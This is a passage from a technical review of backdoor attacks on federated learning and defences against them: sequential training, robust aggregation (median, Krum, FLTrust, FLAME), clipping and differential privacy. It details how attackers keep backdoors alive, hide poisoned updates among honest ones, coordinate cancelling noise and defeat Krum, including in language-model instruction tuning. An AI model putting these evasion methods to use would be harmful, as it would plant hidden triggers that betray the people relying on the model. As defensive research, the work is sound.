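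The honest clients probably stopped removing the backdoor because, over many passes, the network's parameters came to fit both their data and the attacker's, using the green square to tell the two apart. The attacker's data contained only one label, so the attacker's early turns likely pushed the network towards giving that label for every photograph, and honest training removed the backdoor while correcting this. Once the parameters fit both sets of data, training on honest photographs changes them little, so $r$ moves towards one.

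Adding honest clients made surprisingly little difference. When the attacker trained first, the backdoor took hold about 2 passes later with 9 honest clients than with 4, and about 10 passes later with 19. The clients appear to have divided one fixed collection of photographs among themselves, so 4 honest clients had 80% of the data and 19 had 95%. Going from 4 to 19 therefore increased the honest training between attacks by less than a fifth, although the number of turns nearly quintupled. By comparison, if each turn removed a tenth of the change whatever the number of clients, 19 turns would leave only 14% of it.

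The number of training steps in a turn also matters. Nuding reduced the batch size from 512 photographs to 128, giving about four times as many steps on the same data. Clean accuracy then swung between 0% and 95% during the first 50 passes, a much wider range than with the larger batches. More steps let each client pull the model further towards its own data, which helps whichever client is training, whether attacker or honest.

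### What only one client has

An experiment without an attacker helps explain these results. Nuding gave some classes of traffic sign to only one of five clients, so only that client taught them to the model, as with a backdoor. The table shows accuracy over all classes after 100 passes in sequential training, or after the clients had gone through their data 100 times in parallel training. The sequential figures are ranges because the client with the extra classes trained either first or last.

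| Classes that only one client had | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| About a fifth | 91.8–93.5% | 86.3% |
| About half | 91.7–91.8% | 49.9% |

Training in turn preserves what a single client contributes, which is a reason for a hospital with rare cases to favour it. An attacker needs the same property, because the method has no obvious way to preserve honest contributions while excluding dishonest ones.

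The comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel training, however, because Nuding averaged the models after every batch, not after several epochs as in ordinary federated averaging. When ten clients each process one batch, averaging their results updates the shared model once, whereas sequential training updates it ten times. The sequential model therefore has many more steps in which to learn rare classes or a backdoor from the same amount of data.

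Averaging models among five clients, one of them an attacker, delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it. Without scaling, the attack's success rate on traffic signs stayed near zero for the first 60 epochs, then climbed to about 80% by epoch 100 and passed 95% at epoch 145. In larger groups, the rate was below 1%, but those models were also learning more slowly in general, and it is unclear whether the backdoor would have succeeded with much longer training.

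### Beards and glasses

The attack was weaker on faces. Nuding trained a small network to recognise people in the Yale Face Database, which has 11 photographs of each of 15 people. The triggers were a full beard and black glasses, added with a phone app that fits them to each face. The attack aimed to make the network identify anyone wearing the trigger as one particular person.

The table gives attack success rates after 100 passes with a single attacker.

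| Trigger | Honest clients | Attacker last | Attacker first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 4 | 87% | about 67% |
| Beard | 9 | 72% | 57% |
| Glasses | 4 | 81% | 67% |
| Glasses | 9 | 71% | 57% |

Here the order of the clients and the number of honest ones still made a difference at the end of training. Even in the attacker's worst position, with nine honest turns after its own, the backdoor worked more than half the time.

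In parallel training with ten clients, the same kind of data poisoning failed. Its success rate stayed under 30% with the beard trigger, even with three attackers, and reached about 15% with the glasses. Model replacement, a more sophisticated attack, reached 82% with the beard in a group of five, but it lowered clean accuracy from 85% to 72%. The simpler attack on sequential training did better on both measures. An attacker who trained last among five clients reached 87% without any scaling and left clean accuracy unchanged at 92%.

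These figures are imprecise. Nuding gives 87% for the beard in the main account and 88% in a later analysis. The summary of the beard experiments gives 81% as the best result, with clean accuracy of 77%, but those numbers match the results for the glasses. Both triggers also have 57% in the last column, although Nuding writes that the glasses did worse than the beard in every sequential test. At least one number is probably a copying mistake. The triggered test images came from two photographs each of about ten people, so one photograph and its altered copies account for roughly five percentage points.

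The table gives a rough estimate of forgetting, because the attacker-last column shows the model before a stretch of honest turns and the attacker-first column shows it after. With the beard, the success rate fell from 87% to 67% over four honest turns, so it kept 77% of its value, or about 94% per turn. Over nine honest turns it fell from 72% to 57%, keeping 79%, or about 97% per turn. Both cases lost about a fifth in each pass, which fits the idea that the amount of honest training matters more than the number of turns. This may overestimate forgetting, since in the run with four honest clients and the attacker last, the success rate was swinging by only about ten points by the end.

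The face experiments probably also exaggerate forgetting compared with the traffic-sign experiments because some people in the database naturally have beards or wear glasses, so honest clients' photographs partly contradict the backdoor. This is less of a problem with traffic signs, where green squares are rare.

### Who gets the last turn

Mayer, who assisted with the thesis, writes that the attacker's place in the pass has a big impact, while the thesis concludes that the order stops mattering if training goes on long enough. The traffic sign results support both statements, because order mattered a great deal in the first half of training and hardly at all at the end. In the face experiments, order still made a difference after 100 passes.

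It therefore matters who sets the order. If a group of hospitals agrees on a fixed ring, a dishonest hospital that gets the last place keeps it. A coordinator could instead draw a new order for every pass, as Li and Lyu did in their experiments. With ten clients, a single attacker would then train last in about one pass out of ten. In the simple model with $r = 0.9$, an average of 65% of its change remains at the end of a pass, compared with 100% if it always trains last and 39% if it always trains first.

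Several attackers can preserve more of a backdoor between their turns than one attacker can. If two attackers are five places apart in a ring of ten clients, four honest clients train between one attacker's turn and the next, and 66% of the change survives those four turns.

Nuding suggests putting trusted clients at the end of each pass and stopping training once accuracy levels off. This could work in a short run. With the attacker first among five traffic-sign clients, there were about 25 passes during which clean accuracy was above 80% and the backdoor's success rate was still below that level. But a model with 80% clean accuracy is not finished, and continuing towards 95% gives it time to learn the backdoor. After 100 passes, the model had learned the backdoor even when 19 honest clients trained after the attacker. The defence also needs clients that everyone trusts, and their data would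 probably contain no triggers, so training on it would do little to correct the backdoor. Nuding left testing the defence to future work.

### When to measure

A single attack success rate means little unless we know when it was measured, because the model keeps changing within a pass. Early in training, the same traffic-sign model could look thoroughly backdoored just after the attacker's turn and nearly clean four turns later. These swings were smaller after 100 passes but did not always disappear. With the glasses and four honest clients, and with the attacker training first, clean accuracy still swung by about 15 points and attack success by about 20.

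*DROP* (2025), a defence for parallel training, counts an attack as successful only if its success rate stays consistently high once the model's clean accuracy is acceptable. This rules out chance swings between rounds. The standard is sensible for sequential training too, but it can understate the danger there because the swings within a pass follow the order of the turns and are fairly predictable. For example, if everyone knows that the group will deploy the model after pass 100, an attacker with the last turn in that pass doesn't need its backdoor to persist.

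Reporting only the best result can mislead in a similar way. Song and colleagues tested sequential models after each of four clients in a round but tested averaged models only once per round, then reported each method's best score. This gives sequential training four times as many chances at a good score and leaves out the drops between high scores. Backdoor studies would be more informative if they tested after every client's turn and reported both the highest and lowest success rates.

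The thesis does not measure how long a backdoor survives after the attacker leaves. Nuding's attackers took a turn in every pass until training ended, so honest clients never had more than one pass to remove the backdoor. A test like the lifespan measurements of Dao and colleagues would remove the attacker after some number of passes and continue training with only the honest clients.

### Reducing forgetting may protect the backdoor

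Since forgetting also harms honest training, researchers have tried to reduce it. Song and colleagues add a penalty to each client's loss for changing parameters that mattered to earlier clients:

$$\mathcal{L}'_k = \mathcal{L}_k + \sigma \sum_i C_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{prev})^2$$

Here $\theta^{prev}$ is the model that client $k$ received from the previous client, and $C_i$ is a running total of earlier clients' estimates of how important parameter $i$ was to them. The factor $\sigma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start of each pass, the method shrinks every $C_i$ so that old estimates gradually lose influence.

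The penalty worked well in tests with four clients and small networks. When clients had very different mixes of handwritten digits, accuracy was 85.5% with ordinary sequential training, 93.6% with averaging, and 98.0% with sequential training plus the penalty. On CIFAR-10 with equally uneven data, the figures were 24.9%, 33.4% and 42.0%. The three methods were much closer when clients had more similar data.

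Song and colleagues did not include any attackers, but the formula suggests a problem. If the previous client was dishonest, then $\theta^{prev}$ is the backdoored model, and the penalty discourages the next client from moving away from it. In the simple model of forgetting, an honest client without the penalty would eventually train the change away completely, as long as $h$ is above zero. With the penalty, even an endless turn leaves a fraction

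$$\frac{2\sigma C}{h + 2\sigma C}$$

of the change that the client inherited. If $\sigma C$ equals $h$, two thirds remain. A dishonest client could also overstate how important the backdoor's parameters are, and the others would have difficulty checking this, because each client computes its estimates from private data.

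## Robust aggregation: combining updates so that a minority cannot decide

In parallel training, the server has all of a round's updates before it changes the shared model, so it can compare them. Robust aggregation combines these updates using a rule that limits the effect of a dishonest minority. It changes only the server's last step, so the clients train as before.

Plain averaging fails because one client can make the average take any value, which is how model replacement works. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that the same is true of a weighted average, whatever fixed non-zero weights the server uses. To withstand even one dishonest client, the server needs a rule in which an update's influence depends on how it compares with something else.

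### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server lines up the values that the $m$ clients sent for parameter $k$ and takes the middle one:

$$g_k = \mathrm{med}\{x_k^1,\dots,x_k^m\}$$

For the trimmed mean, it discards the largest and smallest values, a share $\beta$ of the clients at each end, and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

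$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x\in U_k} x$$

Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10 for one parameter. The mean is 2.8, although four of the five values are near 1. The median is 1.0. With $\beta = 0.2$, the server drops 0.9 and 10, and the trimmed mean is about 1.03. If the attacker sends ten million instead of 10, the mean rises to about two million, while the median and trimmed mean stay the same.

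The trimmed mean of 1.03 is still slightly above the honest clients' average of 1.0 because the server discarded an honest 0.9 along with the attacker's 10. The attacker would have got the same result by sending 1.1.

Both rules need an honest majority, but only the trimmed mean needs an estimated upper bound on the share of dishonest clients, because $\beta$ must be at least as large as that share.

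### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, treats each update as a whole. The server selects the client update whose nearest neighbours are closest to it and ignores the rest.

Two attackers working together can defeat the obvious rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients send 1, one attacker sends 100, and the other sends 17.5, which is the average of all seven numbers. The average of a set has the smallest total squared distance to its members, so the server picks 17.5.

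Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. If the server wants to tolerate $f$ dishonest clients among $n$, it finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours of each update $V_i$ and adds up their squared distances from it:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j\in N_i}\|V_j - V_i\|^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score. With seven clients and $f=2$, each update's score counts three neighbours. An honest update of 1 scores zero, while the attacker's update of 17.5 scores about 817.

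Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so ten clients can include at most three attackers. The server has to choose $f$ in advance. Honest updates must also be independent draws from the same distribution, and their scatter must be small compared with the length of the true gradient.

Selecting a single update wastes the other clients' work, so in Multi-Krum the server averages several. Blanchard and colleagues select these one at a time, removing each selected update from the candidates before repeating the procedure. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version in which the server scores every update once and averages those with the lowest scores. With a small change to the score, this version tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$.

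### A reference update from the server

With the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, the server can judge clients only against each other. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. It collects a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset, of perhaps 100 examples. In every round it trains the current shared model on these examples, just as a client would, and obtains a reference update $g_0$. Each client's update $g_i$ then gets a trust score, the cosine of its angle to the reference, with negative values set to zero:

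$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the reference update is (1, 0). An update of (−3, 4) has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the reference, so the server ignores it. An update of (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the server shrinks it to the length of the reference update, giving (0.6, 0.8), and weights it by 0.6. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending a longer update. But the shrunken update still changes the second parameter, which the reference update leaves unchanged, and an attacker could use that change to insert a backdoor.

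FLTrust does not need an honest majority. Cao and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 60% of clients dishonest and measured an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. The attackers in that test adapted to the trust score, but they were trying to reduce the model's overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The paper's backdoor attack did not adapt to the rule, and it relied on scaling, which FLTrust cancels when it changes the length of the updates.

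The method needs root data that resemble the clients' data. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. How serious this is depends on the task. A road-sign project could easily photograph 100 signs, but a server that coordinates hospitals may have no patient data.

### Grouping models by direction

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, start from the cosine distance between every pair of returned models:

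$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\langle W_i, W_j\rangle}{\|W_i\|\,\|W_j\|}$$

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups models that lie close together and marks the others as outliers. It works out the number of groups from the data rather than using a fixed number, which an attacker can exploit. For example, if the server always sorts the models into two groups, an attacker who plants two different backdoors at once can probably get the models carrying one of them grouped with the honest models.

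The server uses clustering to drop the models that deviate most in direction, then clips the remaining ones and adds random noise. Nguyen and colleagues do not expect the clustering to catch every backdoored model, because an attacker controls the direction and length of what it sends. They use it to remove the models with the greatest effect, so that the rest need less noise.

FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are dishonest. It is meant to work with any client data, but it groups models by direction, which can separate attackers only if honest models are closer to one another than to the attackers' models.

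All five rules compare models that started from the same base model in the same round. FLTrust compares each update with the server's own update, and the others need several clients' updates at once. The table lists what else each rule needs.

| Rule | Dishonest clients tolerated | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Fewer than half | Honest values for each parameter lie close together |
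| Trimmed mean | At most a share $\beta$, below half | As for the median, plus a known limit on the dishonest share |
| Krum | $f$, where $2f+2<n$ | A chosen $f$, and honest updates with little scatter |
| FLTrust | Any number, in theory | Clean root data similar to the clients' data |
| FLAME | Fewer than half | Honest models point in similar directions |

### What a convergence guarantee covers

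Yin and colleagues proved the following for the trimmed mean. Suppose $m$ clients hold $n$ examples each, all independent draws from one distribution, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients may send anything. In each round, honest clients send the gradient on their own data, and the server takes one step with the trimmed mean, where $\alpha\le\beta\le\tfrac12-\epsilon$ for some $\epsilon>0$. Let $F$ be the expected loss on a new example. Assume that $F$ is strongly convex with constant $\lambda$ and smooth with constant $L$, that the loss on each example is smooth too, and that its partial derivatives rarely take extreme values (formally, they are sub-exponential with parameter $v$). The allowed parameters form a closed, bounded convex set of diameter $D$, which contains the overall minimum $w^*$. With step size $1/L$, the model after $T$ rounds satisfies

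$$\|w^T-w^*\| \le \left(1-\frac{\lambda}{L+\lambda}\right)^T\|w^0-w^*\| + \frac{2}{\lambda}\Delta'$$

$$\Delta' = O\!\left(\frac{d\,v\,\sqrt{\log(nm\hat L D)}}{\epsilon\,\sqrt n}\left(\beta+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)\right)$$

with probability at least $1-4d/(1+nm\hat LD)^d$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\hat L$ is another smoothness constant.

The first term of the bound shrinks to zero with more rounds. The second depends on $\beta$ and remains however long training lasts. With 100 clients, 500 examples each and $\beta=0.1$, the two terms in the last bracket are both 0.1, so, up to constants, the dishonest clients can add about as much error as comes from having only 50,000 examples in total.

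The theorem bounds the distance to $w^*$, the best model for ordinary data, and does not cover triggered inputs. A model with a backdoor could lie within the distance that remains, which may be large because $\Delta'$ contains a factor $d$, often in the millions for a neural network. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both the median and the trimmed mean must still grow with the square root of $d$.

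Neural networks also violate the convexity assumption. For non-convex losses, Yin and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient of $F$ is small in at least one round. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor can meet that condition. The backdoor barely affects how the classifier handles ordinary photographs, so, as in sequential training, those photographs produce hardly any gradient that would remove it.

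Krum has a similar limit. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the model reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", but note that dishonest clients can exploit the noise in honest gradients there. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a backdoor attacker who waits until the model has nearly converged.

The rules work reasonably well in the cases the theorems do cover. Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on 40 machines, 5% of which had systematically wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

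### Hiding among honest updates

An attacker who sends 10 when everyone else sends about 1 is easy to deal with, but a malicious update that lies within the spread of the honest ones is harder.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a simple example of an attack on the median. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the attackers move the parameter in the wrong direction even though most clients are honest.

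A backdoor might use a parameter that matters only when a yellow square is present. Honest clients have no reason to change it, but their training is noisy and their data differ, so five of them might send updates of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. If two attackers each send 0.3, the median is 0.1 and the mean is about 0.09, so the median moves the parameter slightly further towards the backdoor than averaging does. If the honest clients had all sent zero, the median would have been zero and the attack would have failed. The attack therefore depends on the spread of the honest updates, which non-IID data increase.

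The formal bounds show the same dependence. For a slightly adapted Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared distance between the selected update and the honest average is at most

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the honest updates' own mean squared distance from that average. In the example with updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10, $\kappa$ is 8, and the selected update must lie within 0.2 of the honest average. If the honest updates were ten times as scattered, the limit would be 2. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, likewise name non-IID data as a condition that undermines robust aggregation.

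An attacker who stays within the spread of honest updates makes only small changes in each round, so robust rules are a good defence against an attacker who gets only one round. Over hundreds of rounds, however, small changes in the same direction add up.

### How the rules do against backdoors

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) reports an early set of tests. The attack altered about 1% of the parameters, those that mattered least for ordinary accuracy, and adjusted the trigger to fit the model. One of the defences tested was Bulyan, a stricter relative of Krum that requires $n\ge 4f+3$ for $n$ clients and $f$ attackers. With the 20 clients used, the limit was four attackers. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.4% with two attackers, 61.2% with four, which is still within the limit, and 88.9% with eight. Fang and Chen still recommended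 Bulyan as one of the two most helpful defences they tested, for cases where some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

*BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, covers more attacks under the same conditions. The table adds the defences to the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison of attack success rates.

| Rule | Fixed patch | DBA | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
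| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 3.4% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

The median and trimmed mean hardly helped, and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence against every attack where a worse result was possible. Dao and colleagues explain that the attackers poisoned less than a third of each batch, so their updates differed only subtly from honest ones.

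However, part of the gap may be due to differences in the server learning rate. Under the median, the fixed patch peaked at 90.9% but lasted only 6 rounds after the attack ended, whereas under plain averaging it peaked at 70.5% and lasted 263 rounds. Backdoors typically appear and disappear quickly when the server learning rate is high, and the benchmark set a common rate only for the defences that use one.

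FLAME's poor results come from its filter. Against the fixed patch, it caught 11.5% of the dishonest updates, and 4.1% of the updates it removed were dishonest. Removing updates at random would have done better, since at least one in ten updates was dishonest in the rounds that Dao and colleagues counted. The attackers' models were probably closer to the main group than those of honest clients with unusual data were. Nguyen and colleagues had reported that FLAME removes backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy. Dao and colleagues warn that the clustering is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the two sets of results.

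Krum did best, perhaps because it accepts or rejects each update as a whole. But when it selects a malicious update, that update becomes the entire change to the shared model. This may be why edge-case backdoors on FEMNIST succeeded 96.5% of the time under Krum and 91.6% under plain averaging. The benchmark also gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have.

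The ranking was different when the attackers scaled up their updates and took part in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.8%, the median to 49.8% and Krum to 75.8%. Dao and colleagues suggest that Krum failed because the scaled updates lay far from the honest ones but close to each other. This explanation works only if the round had more attackers than Krum was set to tolerate. Otherwise, at least two of the neighbours used to score each attacker's update would have been honest and therefore far away.

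Newer tests of Krum also give mixed results. In a four-client experiment on predicting wear in aircraft engines, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 94.9% with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. Krum's theoretical guarantee does not explain this result, because it requires more than four clients even against one attacker.

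The attackers in BackFed did not know which aggregation rule the server used. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) shows that an attacker who knows the rule can do much better. A simple scaled backdoor succeeded 7.9% of the time under Krum and 5.4% under Multi-Krum, but an update trained to score well under Krum succeeded almost 100% of the time under both, while clean accuracy stayed above 91%. An older method by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which disguises the update by penalising its distance from normal updates, also reached 76.0% under Krum and 99.5% under Multi-Krum.

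An honest majority can also be hard to define. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested language models trained on many clients' text. Krum kept the attack success rate close to zero when most clients had only clean data. It failed when a little poisoned text was spread over many clients, because nearly every update was slightly poisoned and none stood out.

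Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that many defences that supposedly need no knowledge of the attacker rely on hidden assumptions, for example that dishonest updates are unusually long. They propose a server that chooses adaptively among several rules. They also designed a new attack that does 5 to 15% more damage than earlier ones, so they do not regard the problem as solved.

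### Honest clients with unusual data

A rule that discards outlying updates also discards those from honest clients with unusual data. In Dao and colleagues' tests, FLAME removed 39.3% of updates in rounds with no attackers. If a hospital has rare cases, the server might ignore its updates in most rounds.

Robust aggregation can also lower average accuracy. When Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch without any attack, plain averaging reached 74.8%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. They also tested the robust learning rate, which reverses the server's step for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction. It held the fixed patch's success rate to 11.3% on CIFAR-10, but a model trained with it from scratch was only 27.9% accurate.

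Averaging more updates recovers some of the loss. Multi-Krum reached 72.5% in the same kind of test, although its assumed number of attackers was set to zero, so it had nothing to remove. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one computed from a root dataset instead of with each other, so its scores depend on what that dataset contains. If the 100 root examples include no rare cases, a hospital with many rare cases may get a low trust score.

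### When the server cannot see individual updates

These rules need each client's update, but secure aggregation shows the server only the combined update. A sum of 14 could come from five clients who sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 10, or from five who each sent 2.8. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that the server has full access to every client's update, as do Dao and colleagues throughout their benchmark. A group that uses secure aggregation to protect patients' data gives up these defences, at least in their ordinary form.

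Nguyen and colleagues offer a way around this with a version of FLAME that uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing the private inputs. This version still filters the models, but no one sees an individual client's model. It needs much more computation than secure aggregation, which only adds the updates together, because FLAME has to calculate the distance between every pair of models and then cluster them.

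## Clipping and noise: limiting what one update can do

Robust aggregation compares an update with other updates or with a reference. Norm clipping only measures its length. If an update $\Delta$ is longer than a bound $S$, the server shrinks it to length $S$ and keeps its direction:

$$\mathrm{clip}_S(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|/S)}$$

With $S=5$, clipping shortens an update of (6, 8), which has length 10, to (3, 4) and leaves an update of (1, 2) unchanged. The result depends only on the update and the bound, so clipping works on a single update and needs no honest majority, clean data or guess at the number of attackers. But it doesn't identify attackers, and a malicious update within the bound passes through unchanged.

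When a server clips ten updates to a maximum length of $S$ and averages them, one client can move the shared model by at most $S/10$ in a round. This defeats model replacement, which needs an update about ten times as long as usual. The server can also add a little random noise to every parameter to try to disrupt what remains of the backdoor.

### Early success and the reply to it

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise in 2018. They found that the attack still worked if the attacker controlled 5% of a round's clients, and that clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced clean accuracy.

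A year later, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker aimed to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker controlled one client in every round, knew the bound and kept its updates within it.

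In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting the norm to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A limit of 5 stopped it only when combined with a small amount of noise. Sun and colleagues called this combination weak differential privacy because the noise was too small to protect privacy. They gave no rule for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

Their honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s from the targeted writers, so honest training worked against the backdoor. In 2020, Wang and colleagues responded with edge-case attacks, which use inputs that honest clients rarely have, and trained their malicious models to stay close to the shared model.

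Clipping and noise also gave weaker results in tests on text. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), found that clipping at 10 left attack success rates of 60 to 70% on three Reddit tasks. On tweets, clipping at 15 left a rate of 43%, and adding noise lowered this to 35%. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changed only the parameters that represent a few rare words. With the tightest clipping bound that preserved clean accuracy, the backdoor ended up almost as strong as without clipping.

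In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the effect of clipping depended heavily on how often the attacker took part. Clipping stopped the one-off scaled attack on CIFAR-10 and cut its success rate on handwritten characters from 87.6% to 0.5%. The table gives the results for attackers who took part whenever the server picked them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no defence | CIFAR-10: clipping | FEMNIST: no defence | FEMNIST: clipping |
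|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| DBA | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

Clipping made little difference except against DBA on CIFAR-10. These attackers did not scale their updates, so the updates were probably about as large as honest ones. Clipping lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.3% for a model trained from scratch.

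### Enough noise for a guarantee

With more noise, clipping can give a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. A random training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ has client-level $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client's data and any set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in E]+\delta$$

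In other words, no single client can greatly change the odds of ending up with any particular kind of model. If $\delta$ is zero and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, one client can change a probability by about 10%. If $\epsilon$ is 5, it can change it 148-fold. To achieve this, a server clips the updates of the $m$ clients in a round and adds normally distributed noise to their sum:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i}\mathrm{clip}_S(\Delta_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2S^2 I)\right)$$

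The value of $\epsilon$ grows with every round, so a long training run needs more noise for the same guarantee.

The definition is about privacy, but it also limits attackers, as Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved. For a given input, let $F_A$ be the confidence in the most likely class, averaged over many random training runs, and let $F_B$ be the same for the runner-up. With $\delta=0$, their theorem says that the averaged prediction stays the same as long as the number of dishonest clients is below

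$$K = \frac{1}{2\epsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

Suppose honestly trained models give a stop sign with a yellow square an average confidence of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.05 for the runner-up. With $\epsilon=1$ over all of training, $K$ is 1.4, so one dishonest client cannot change the prediction. With $\epsilon=0.5$, two dishonest clients cannot change it. With $\epsilon=8$, $K$ is 0.2, so the theorem does not guarantee protection against even one.

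The theorem covers inputs with triggers and makes no assumption about the attacker's method, unlike the convergence theorems for robust aggregation. It applies to the average over many training runs, though, not to a single trained model. More noise also brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together, so Xie and colleagues got the best certificates at moderate levels of privacy.

The noise harms the model's performance because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If each of a million parameters gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the noise has length 25, five times Sun and colleagues' looser bound. The problem is worse for large language models. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested clipping at 5 with noise added to each client's update. The largest noise that kept training stable had a standard deviation of only 0.0005 per parameter. Even this amount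 made the model less useful, and the paper does not present it as a practical privacy defence.

Noise can also interfere with other defences. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of differential privacy that protects single training examples, in which the clients add the noise themselves. In one test on handwritten digits, 6 of the 30 clients in each round were attackers. When the attackers skipped the noise, a detector called DeepSight removed 96% of their updates and none of the honest ones, and the attack success rate was 10.7%. When they added noise as the honest clients did, DeepSight removed no updates and the success rate was 95.6%.

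A client that adds its own noise can therefore choose whichever option suits it. Li and colleagues also showed that attackers can coordinate their noise so that each update looks ordinary but the noise cancels in the sum. Their attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. For noise to limit attackers, someone other than the client has to add it.

### CRFL: clipping the model itself

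*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies both steps to the shared model instead of the updates. After averaging, the server shrinks the parameter vector to a length of at most $\rho_t$, adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter and sends the result to the clients. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input.

The certificate states how large a trigger the vote can withstand. If a single attacker strikes in one round, the prediction is the same as without the attack for any trigger of size

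$$\|u\| < \frac{\sigma\sqrt{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)}}{\sqrt{2}\;L\,a\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,b\,\sqrt{P}}, \qquad P=\prod_{t}\left(2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho_t}{\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes, and $L$ bounds how much the gradient can change when an example changes. The attacker has weight $a$ in the average, scales its update by $\gamma$, and takes $\tau$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$ with a share $b$ of each batch poisoned. $P$ is a product with one factor for each later round, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

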